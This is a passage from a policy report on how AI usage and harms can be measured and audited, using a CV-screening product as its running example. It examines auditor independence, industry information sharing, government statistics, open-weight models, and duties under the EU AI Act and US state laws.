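The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants account for some of that figure, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

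Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so the experiment doesn't show what central payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had no separate comparison group for it. They expect that without back-checks, auditors would simply have pocketed the higher fee. They also warn that auditors and back-checkers might collude over a longer period.

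### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over to AI audits. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. AI developers also control access to their next models, and Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors may soften their findings to keep that access. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove this pressure unless their access was also guaranteed.

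Back-checks could work for usage figures. A second team could reread a random fifth of the conversations that the auditor had judged. This would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a stored conversation stays the same while a factory's emissions change from week to week. But the engineers in Gujarat followed a standard method, and two honest reviewers may disagree about what counts as discrimination. Hicke and Tomlinson's two readers often disagreed on a simpler question, whether a chatbot had finished a task. Paying auditors for accuracy could then reward those who guess what the second team will say.

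Random assignment requires a pool of auditors who can all do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Frontier AI has far fewer, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies they would audit. There are also few clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client that provides 10–15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could easily stay below that level. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is complex, which would probably suit audits of AI companies.

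The regulator is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that enforced them, so a factory could lose its electricity because of a truthful report. No comparable limit applies to the 0.1% figure. If an honest auditor reported that the true rate was 0.3%, the developer could publish a correction and continue as before.

Brundage and colleagues list several other sources of funding for auditors, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers in high-risk sectors, and a levy on the industry. They don't choose among these because evidence is scarce, and they cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few exceptions. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about harm that leads to claims, and an applicant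 who never learns why software rejected her won't file a claim.

### Voluntary audits and audits as a shield

In September 2026, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to admitting outside auditors and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could recheck a figure every month, which would help keep results current. Their usefulness depends largely on who chooses and pays them, which records they can open, and whether they can publish without the company's permission. A company can also withdraw a voluntary commitment unless a contract or law prevents it.

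A company may also use an audit to deflect questions. Suppose the developer passes an audit of its chat application, and an employer later complains that the CV product ranks people unfairly. The developer could respond with a genuine certificate that covers only the chat application. Brundage and colleagues call a related mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume the rest are similar.

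They also want audits to help companies that adopt AI show in court that they took reasonable care. That seems fair if the auditor examined whatever later went wrong, but it gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest audit that will serve as a defence. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits.

They suggest several safeguards. The auditor should state what the audit covered and left out, and whether the company refused access to anything. If the company refused without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. The board should receive the full report, and if the company publishes a summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. If the audit didn't cover the ranking, a rejected applicant's lawyer could then learn that from the summary.

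## Can industry bodies or public authorities measure what no single company sees?

An auditor normally examines one company at a time, and some kinds of use become visible only when someone combines the records of several.

Suppose four developers each investigate any account that sends them more than 200 suspicious requests a month. A fraudster who sends 150 to each developer stays under the limit, although he sends 600 in total. All four developers could pass an audit of their monitoring and still miss him. They could lower the limit to 100, but they would then investigate more innocent customers.

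Deployers have a similar problem when many of them rely on one model. Five companies might sell competing hiring tools built on the same model. If an update lowers the scores of people with career breaks, it affects the customers of all five, but each seller sees only its own rankings. The host knows that all five use the model but not who gets hired. Stein and colleagues think monitoring could reveal that a few systems screen CVs for many companies.

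Effects on a whole economy are even harder to see from inside a company. To find out whether AI reduces hiring of junior staff, a researcher has to compare employers that use AI with employers that don't, and developers have no records of the latter.

An industry body, which companies fund or belong to, could pool its members' records. A public authority could ask companies for their records or pass a law that requires them.

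### What companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

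- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in models, such as prompts that get around their safeguards ("jailbreaks").
- **Threats:** attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who might be behind the attempts.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members can use the information they receive only for approved safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or testing their models.

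None of this measures use, because members don't pool figures on how many people use their models or for what. The agreement doesn't clearly cover the fraudster either, because he attacks the people he defrauds and not the models. If he used a jailbreak, one member could warn the others about it, but he could still move to a non-member such as xAI or a Chinese developer. An unfair hiring tool fits none of the categories.

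The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Forum says the sharing led to improvements at member companies, but the update gives no figures, such as how many warnings members exchanged or how many accounts they closed as a result. Some of the material is too dangerous to publish, though a count of warnings would not be. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders can't tell how members enforce the agreement, or whether they do, because it is not public.

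The clearest example of tracking one actor across several developers concerns the companies' own property. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to share information through the Forum about Chinese-linked efforts to copy their models by training rival models on their output, according to a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD (2026). FDD welcomes the plan but thinks further sharing will require more explicit government oversight. The plan suggests that competitors can pool records when they are all losing money to the same people.

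Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, works on common practices. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023, later expanded) suggests that developers, hosts and application makers agree on a standard for reporting how people use models. They could then regularly publish total usage and the number of rule violations. If 50 companies used the same definition of "screening job applicants", for example, someone could add up their figures. But the guidance is optional, so it doesn't require any company to publish them.

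### Trust among members, and what it costs

The Forum favors a private channel, arguing that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. It wants to keep this channel separate from incident reports to the authorities, because companies would warn rivals less often if each warning triggered a legal duty. This seems right for urgent threats. A security team that discovers a new jailbreak should be able to call its counterparts without first asking a lawyer whether the call creates legal liability.

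However, the same protection keeps the information from anyone who could hold a member accountable. The Forum's brief mentions no penalty for a member that withholds a warning, and the public cannot find out when one does.

Members also decide what the agreement covers. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a narrow scope brings together the teams that can fix a problem and spares them many irrelevant reports. That is a good reason to keep complaints about hiring out of a channel for cyberattacks, but it doesn't explain why the companies have no other channel for those complaints.

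Competition law is a further obstacle, more to sharing usage figures than to sharing jailbreaks. If OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged their request volumes by industry, each would learn where the other was winning customers, and they could use the figures to divide the market between them. A neutral organisation could collect the figures and publish only totals, but even totals can reveal too much. If two hosts serve nearly all the hospitals in a country, either one can subtract its own volume from the total to estimate the other's.

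US regulators are wary of cooperation between AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they could look like "moat digging", according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worried that the leading companies would entrench themselves. A proposal to pool usage figures would probably face the same suspicion, even if its purpose was to inform the public.

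Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would likely support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The reporting rules could make companies' incident reports easier to compare, but the listed tasks do not include counting use. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round of assessments.

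Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel its members, and it answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies planned to start without government oversight, so their body would lack one of FINRA's main sources of accountability.

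### The case for governments

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should lead because companies have records but little reason to publish them, and civil society groups, though they have exposed many harms, mostly work from public sources. Governments can require companies to report, act as a neutral party when reporting is voluntary, and pay for the follow-up. Stein and colleagues also cite research on drug safety studies as evidence that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

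The argument draws on examples from other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration combines data on whole populations with doctors' observations of individual patients, and can add a warning to a drug or take it off the market. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reporting in hospitals works best when a standard corrective action follows. These cases show that public monitoring can work if someone has the power and money to act on it. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a drug stays the same for years while a host can replace a model overnight.

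Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could begin to request. The last column of the table applies some of them to the CV product.

| Figure | What a government could learn | Drawback | For the CV product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total users and requests | Where use is growing | Coarse, and a survey may be enough | The seller's requests disappear into the host's total |
| Requests by industry | Whether a critical industry relies too heavily on AI or on a few suppliers | Shows competitors where the gaps in the market are | The host may count every request under "software" |
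| Requests by region | Whether the economy changes more where people use AI more | Shows competitors where the gaps are | The host may know only the seller's address |
| Minutes a month when the host's service is down | How much harm outages could cause | Competition already pushes hosts to avoid outages | Recruiters have to read the CVs themselves |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening | Which uses regulators should examine first | Shows competitors where the gaps are | The seller could supply this easily |
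| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Whether people rely on AI too much, or safeguards fail | Privacy, and people who agree to share may be unusual | A recruiter's consent doesn't cover the applicants |

The second row has a serious weakness. Stein and colleagues suggest sorting requests by statisticians' standard industry codes. But the host's customer is the seller, a software company. If the seller sends a million requests a month on behalf of warehouses, hospitals and shops, the host could honestly report a million requests from the software industry. A government that wanted the true picture would have to ask this seller and thousands of others which industries their customers belong to.

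Regional figures can mislead for a different reason. If youth employment fell fastest in the cities with the most AI use, AI might be the cause, or those cities might have had more technology companies that were cutting staff anyway.

### Getting the figures from companies

The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes the results for economic research. Stein and Dunlop suggest this as a model for AI. Regular totals would let statisticians follow changes from month to month without any official needing to read a prompt. But a card payment comes with an amount, a date and a type of shop, while a prompt has no agreed category. Hosts would have to classify requests in the same way before their figures could be added together, and someone would have to check that they did.

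A government can ask for such data or demand it. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but Stein and colleagues warn that the companies on the best terms with the government may supply the most information, which would bias the results. For mandatory requests, they point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the statistics office compel businesses to answer its surveys.

According to Stein and Dunlop, no government in 2024 yet had the power to routinely obtain comparable figures from AI companies. Competition authorities could ask which businesses used which models, but mostly during merger investigations. Newer plans focus on safety. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would make frontier AI companies report incidents quickly, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists no duty to supply usage statistics.

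A register of models would be a more modest first step. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that national governments keep a confidential database of the most capable models. Developers would have to register a model before release and review the entry twice a year, and would face a fine based on their turnover if they failed to comply. Businesses that use a model would have to check that it was on the register.

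Each entry would include a summary of how the developer monitors its model after release. An official could see that a developer samples conversations every day but not what it found in them. A regulator would still know which companies have results to ask for.

### Asking businesses directly

A statistical office can also collect data without relying on the AI companies. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and Stein and colleagues cite this as a way to study AI's effects on employment. A good survey samples from all businesses, so it covers customers of every developer as well as businesses that use no AI. The office can then compare users with non-users, which a developer can't do with its own records.

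The results depend on what the person who fills in the form knows. An office manager at a warehouse company may not know that the CV product contains a language model, and may report in good faith that the company doesn't use AI. The host's records would not contain that mistake.

The wording of a survey matters just as much. Suppose one version asks whether a business uses AI to produce goods or services, and another asks whether it uses AI in any part of its work. The warehouse company, which uses AI only for hiring, could answer no to the first and yes to the second. If a statistical office switched from the narrow question to the broad one, the share of businesses reporting AI use would jump even if no business had changed anything. To tell how much of the rise was real, the office could give each version to half the sample for one round and compare the results.

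Even with a perfect survey question, researchers have to choose whether to count firms or workers. Suppose 90 firms have 10 workers each and 10 firms have 200 each. If only the large firms use AI, 10% of firms use it, but those firms employ 69% of the workers (2,000 out of 2,900). Someone studying the spread of technology might want the 10%, and someone studying jobs would want the 69%.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't distinguish a firm that sends ten prompts a week from one that sends ten million. Hosts can measure that difference exactly. A statistical office with both sources could use the survey to find out how many firms use AI, and the hosts' records to find out how much they use it.

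### Incident databases

Neither source shows who was harmed. Civil society groups have built several public incident databases, and Stein and colleagues say researchers have used them to classify AI harms and estimate their scale.

Because these databases rely on news reports and other public channels, they contain only the harms that someone noticed, connected with AI and made public. They are likely to include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but probably not a ranking tool that keeps placing a woman's applications near the bottom, because she doesn't know that software ranked her. Recorded incidents can rise because AI is causing more harm, or only because journalists have become more interested in it.

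The databases also lack usage totals, which are needed to calculate incident rates. Suppose one hiring tool has drawn 30 complaints over 3 million applications, and another has drawn 10 over 200,000. The second has fewer complaints but a higher rate, at 50 per million applications compared with 10. Only the sellers or their hosts know how many applications each tool has processed, which is why Stein and colleagues want governments to link incidents with usage.

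Companies could fill some of the gaps themselves. Partnership on AI suggests they contribute anonymised cases to the AI Incident Database, one of the public collections. It admits that reporting channels work only if people know about them and are willing to use them. Stein and colleagues propose cheap first steps for governments. For example, an office that already catalogues AI risks could collect evidence of harm from public sources. Governments could later gather AI cases from the regulators of particular industries, or set up an ombudsman to whom anyone could report harm.

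The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow, precise definitions of the incidents that companies must report to the authorities, and wants near-misses to go through voluntary channels. It warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones. That is a real risk, especially for a small office, but near-misses are often the best early warning, and officials would learn about them only if companies chose to pass them on. An authority could reduce the burden by asking for a monthly count of near-misses by type, and for full details only when a count rises sharply.

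### Surveillance and trade secrets

The most serious objection to government monitoring is that it could become surveillance. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics. Stein and Dunlop, who favour monitoring, accept that political freedom is limited when governments scan people's chats, particularly where those governments are becoming more authoritarian. They compare an extreme version of this to much-criticised plans to scan private WhatsApp messages.

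One answer is to collect less data. A statistical office needs to know how many requests concern CV screening, but it doesn't need the CVs. Stein and Dunlop also mention the option of monitoring only businesses that operate in high-risk fields or use autonomous AI agents. This would cover the CV product, since hiring is one of their examples of a highly consequential use. It would leave private conversations unmonitored, but would also miss harm to people who use chatbots at home.

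Totals are much safer than transcripts, but they are not harmless. If a district has one hospital, the district's total for medical requests describes that hospital. A government could also start with categories such as hiring and medicine and later add one for organising protests, using the system the hosts had already built. A law that fixes the list of categories and bars the police from using the data would help as long as the government obeyed it. People who don't trust their government to obey it have good reason to prefer surveys, because a business or a person can at least see a survey and answer it themselves.

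Companies object that usage figures would reveal trade secrets. For example, a host that reports strong demand from law firms and almost none from farms shows its rivals where to find unserved customers. This would hurt the host but might benefit everyone else, and Stein and colleagues suggest that publishing limited information could encourage useful competition. To protect companies, a statistical office could also delay publication by six months and combine the figures for small industries.

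Alternatively, the government could receive the figures and keep them secret. Stein and colleagues note that where governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. If a regulator kept secret that one model ranked job applicants at half the country's large employers, researchers could not ask whether the regulator had done enough about it.

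Governments also have secrets. A statistical office is unlikely to publish how much its country's intelligence agencies use AI, so public data will probably be weakest on the government's own use.

### Open-weight models

Almost everything so far depends on a host that sees the requests, and the developer of an open-weight model may see none of them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, proposes measuring use at the point of distribution. Sites that offer models for download would count downloads, and companies that run models for others would count requests or users. Both would publish regular reports on which models people were adopting across the economy. The proposal would cover both open and closed models without depending on developers that have no usage data to report. The report also mentions an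 alternative, market surveillance by government agencies, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has begun to explore.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A programmer's automated test might download the same model 500 times a week without anyone reading the model's output, while a hospital group might download it once and use it on 10 million patient records. People also adapt open models and publish the results under new names, so a count of the original's downloads would miss everyone who uses an adapted version. A download also doesn't show whether someone wants the model for medical notes or for fraud.

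Request counts are better, but only hosts that run the model can supply them. Partnership on AI points out that these hosts can monitor use directly and enforce their rules. Their counts miss any use by people who run the model on their own computers. Running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill, so most users may prefer a host, but Partnership on AI considers it an open question whether they do. The hosts' figures would be nearly complete if hosts handled 90% of requests to a model, and would miss more than half of the use if they handled 40%, but the figures alone would not show which was the case.

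The missing usage probably also differs from that of a host's customers. A hospital may run a model on its own computers to protect patients' records, and a fraudster may do so to avoid monitoring.

Researchers can learn something without help from hosts or developers. To build their map of the AI industry, Cen and colleagues ran automated web searches, then had a language model read the results and record which organisations supplied, funded or worked with which others. The map can show which companies have announced products based on a particular open model, but not how much the model is used. Its coverage is best around large model providers, and more than half of the organisations appear only once or twice.

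Another approach is to look for a model's output in public, as researchers did with Grok's images. Watermarks, hidden marks that identify output as AI-made, could make this easier. But Partnership on AI notes that people who run an open model themselves can skip the step that adds the watermark, and that no robust method exists for watermarking text.

The only remaining way to measure private use on private computers is to ask the users. A business survey could include a question about whether the firm runs AI models on its own machines, and which models it runs. The hospital might well answer, particularly if the law required it to and the statistical office kept individual answers confidential, but the fraudster would not.

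## Which duties does the law give to each party?

Only a law can give a statistical office the power to make a hospital answer a survey, or a regulator the power to make a developer report an incident. As of December 2026, the most detailed law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them in July 2026.

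The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the CV product.

### Who is who in the AI Act

The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than many writers on AI do, to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The 40 employers are therefore deployers, while the seller and the developer are both "providers". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* finds this unhelpful and keeps "deployer" for the company in the middle, which here is the seller.

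| Term in the AI Act | Who that is | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | The company that trained the language model |
| Downstream provider | A deployer that builds a model into a product | The seller, which is also the provider of a high-risk system |
| Deployer | A deployer that uses a system in its own work | Each of the 40 employers |
| No separate term | A host that did not develop the model | A cloud company that runs the model |

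Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on all of a provider's duties without realising it.

The Omnibus changed what the chatbot's maker would then have to give the employer. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker must provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service may be enough to do that.

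The seller of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must also agree in writing on the information and access the seller needs to comply. Developers of open-weight general-purpose models have this duty too, but makers of other free and open-source components do not.

### What the seller and the employers must monitor

Article 72 gives the main monitoring duty to the seller, which must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act. This data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. Article 26 also requires employers to inform the seller "where relevant", but doesn't list what is relevant. A seller that wants to know which applicants got the job should therefore require this information in its contracts.

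The Commission was originally going to write a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, both due by 2 September 2027. This change is meant to let companies fit their monitoring to their own organisation. But two sellers of hiring software may then measure different things, and an authority would struggle to compare them.

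The employers' duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must:

- assign competent people to oversee the system
- monitor it on the basis of the seller's instructions
- keep the logs it generates for at least six months, if they control those logs
- tell applicants that they are subject to the system

Keeping logs for at least six months gives a rejected applicant much longer to become suspicious than the 30 days for which Anthropic and its customers keep prompts. The CV product's logs are probably on the seller's servers, but Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for logs that a provider controls.

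The instructions are a weaker point because the seller writes them and so largely decides what the employers look for. If the instructions mention only crashes and error messages, an employer could follow them fully and never check whom the ranking rejects.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use AI to identify people from recorded material, such as camera footage, to report on that use to the authorities every year, even when nothing has gone wrong. They can leave out sensitive police information. Article 26 requires no such report from employers that use AI to hire.

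### How an employer's observation should reach the authority

Suppose a recruiter notices that the CV product puts nearly every applicant with a career break near the bottom, and that most of them are women. Once all the duties apply, her observation should travel as follows:

1. Her employer decides whether this is a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination could qualify.
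2. The employer immediately informs the seller, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. If it can't reach the seller, it takes over the seller's reporting duty.
3. The seller reports to the authority under Article 73 once it finds that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
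4. The seller investigates. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, according to Mishcon de Reya.
5. A public body that enforces discrimination law can obtain the seller's documentation through the authority, if it needs it for its work.

If the employer has reason to think the system is risky even when its staff follow the instructions, it must also stop using it.

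The procedure begins only when an employer recognises an incident. The woman who applied to 15 employers looked like a weak candidate to each of them, so none would have had anything to report. She could complain to the authority herself, but she would first need a reason to suspect the software.

These articles also don't require the seller to tell the developer that its model marks down career breaks, so rival products built on the same model could keep doing it. The seller may well contact the developer anyway if it can't fix the problem alone, and their written agreement could require the seller to do so.

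Employers will also need to know what counts as a serious incident. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on this in September 2025, after its deadline. It had still not issued the final version by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### What the Omnibus postponed

Articles 25 and 26 do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved them, along with most of the other rules on high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had still not appointed an authority that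 could receive the recruiter's report.

It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. The duties to monitor and report incidents are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they have little to apply to because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter.

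The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. The seller could therefore launch the CV product in November 2027 and sign up new employers for years without taking on any of these duties, provided it did not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

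The amended article does not make clear whether replacing the language model inside the product counts as a significant change. It probably should, since a new model can reorder the whole ranking. If it doesn't, employers could be using a very different system in 2030 under an exemption for the one they bought in 2027.

### Why model developers have different duties

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

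Under Article 53, developers must document their models and tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". Article 53 does not require any developer to find out how other companies use its model.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A company may have to report under both Article 55 and Article 73, and the law firm Latham & Watkins recommends that such companies align their reporting.

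A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to keep monitoring their models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback, watching public forums, or analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. They also promise to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. The chapter concentrates on four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not require signatories to count how many companies use their models to screen CVs.

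The law divides these duties this way because the dangers have different origins. A hiring tool is risky because of its purpose. The seller chooses that purpose, and employers see its effects. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon exists in every product that contains the model, and usually only the developer can reduce it. Each rule therefore puts the duty on a company that can act on the danger. But the seller studies one product and the developer looks for extreme risks, so neither has to study how all the hiring tools built on one model affect applicants.

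The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems in which one company makes both the model and the product, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If the developer sold its own CV-ranking tool, it would report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Office can enter the developer's premises, examine its records, appoint outside auditors, and order it to keep data, which could matter if it normally deletes prompts. A company that resists faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

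### Should companies that modify models have duties of their own?

The seller of the CV product has duties because hiring is a high-risk use, whether or not the seller altered the model. A company that alters a model for a use that isn't high-risk may have almost none. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers whether that should change. It defines "downstream developers" as anyone who modifies another company's model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of data). The definition excludes companies that use a model unmodified.

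The case for new duties is that small changes to a model can undo the original developer's safety work, and the developer can't foresee all the changes or their effects. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of what the original training cost, and even training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Some modifications also make models more capable. Most of the techniques that Williams and colleagues cite improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

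Current EU rules apply to very few companies that modify AI models. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Someone who removes a model's safeguards using 1% of that computation is well below the threshold.

One argument against giving legal duties to developers who modify existing AI models is that there are so many of them. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using a Microsoft service that allows such changes grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Many of these developers are also small, and they often know too little about the original model to test it properly. Confirmed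 cases of harm from modified models are scarce, though Williams and colleagues suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

Lawmakers could instead make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications, for example by restricting what customers can fine-tune. This would keep the number of regulated companies small. But the developer of an open-weight model has much less control over what others do with it, and a regulator could not step in directly if a developer's safeguards failed. Developers might also be overcautious and forbid useful changes.

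Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for the original developers. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* favours spreading duties more widely, according to how much each company contributes to a risk, knows about it, and can do to prevent it. The company that uses the system would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft funded that research, although the proposal would probably give companies like Microsoft more duties.

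The two proposals differ less on reporting than on testing. A duty to report serious incidents to the original developer would cost a small company far less than a duty to test for dangerous abilities. Reporting would also give developers information they can't get from their own logs.

### Liability for defective software

Williams and colleagues also mention the option of leaving regulation unchanged and clarifying how liability law applies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive clarifies some of this. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

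The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer. If a defective component caused the problem, they can also claim from the component's maker, provided the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its inclusion. A patient hurt by a medical device that contains a language model might therefore have a claim against both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the device's design or the manufacturer's instructions.

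Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or a missing safety update within the maker's control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

These rules don't oblige a company to measure use, but they give companies a reason to notice problems after a sale. They also give claimants a way to obtain records, since a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. Courts can also help claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity.

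The directive would not help the applicants in the CV example, because discrimination or a lost job opportunity is not enough for a claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data.

### State and city laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The plan must cover their approach to using outside assessors, but SB 53 does not require an audit. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent danger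 of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in scope but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law would require anyone to check the CV product, even if it treated many applicants unfairly.

In 2025, California considered but did not enact two bills on AI auditing and certification. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

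Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing to assess its effects every year and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of finding discrimination. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, then replaced it with a narrower one in 2026 before those duties took effect.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to what the applicants need. Since 2023, it has required employers to have an independent auditor check certain automated hiring tools each year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. If the law covers the CV product, someone has to measure its effects on different groups. But the fines are small, and comparing selection rates can't show whether the software rejected the right people.

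### What each law requires

| Law and status | Party | What it must measure | Who is told | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26; from December 2027 for hiring | Employer | How the system operates; serious incidents | The seller, then the national authority | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73; since August 2026 on paper | Seller | Performance over the system's lifetime; serious incidents | The national authority, or the AI Office if the seller also made the model | Mostly for national law; up to €15 million or 3% in AI Office cases |
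| AI Act, Article 53; in force | Developer | Nothing about use | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request | Up to €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 55; in force | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Systemic risks; serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% |
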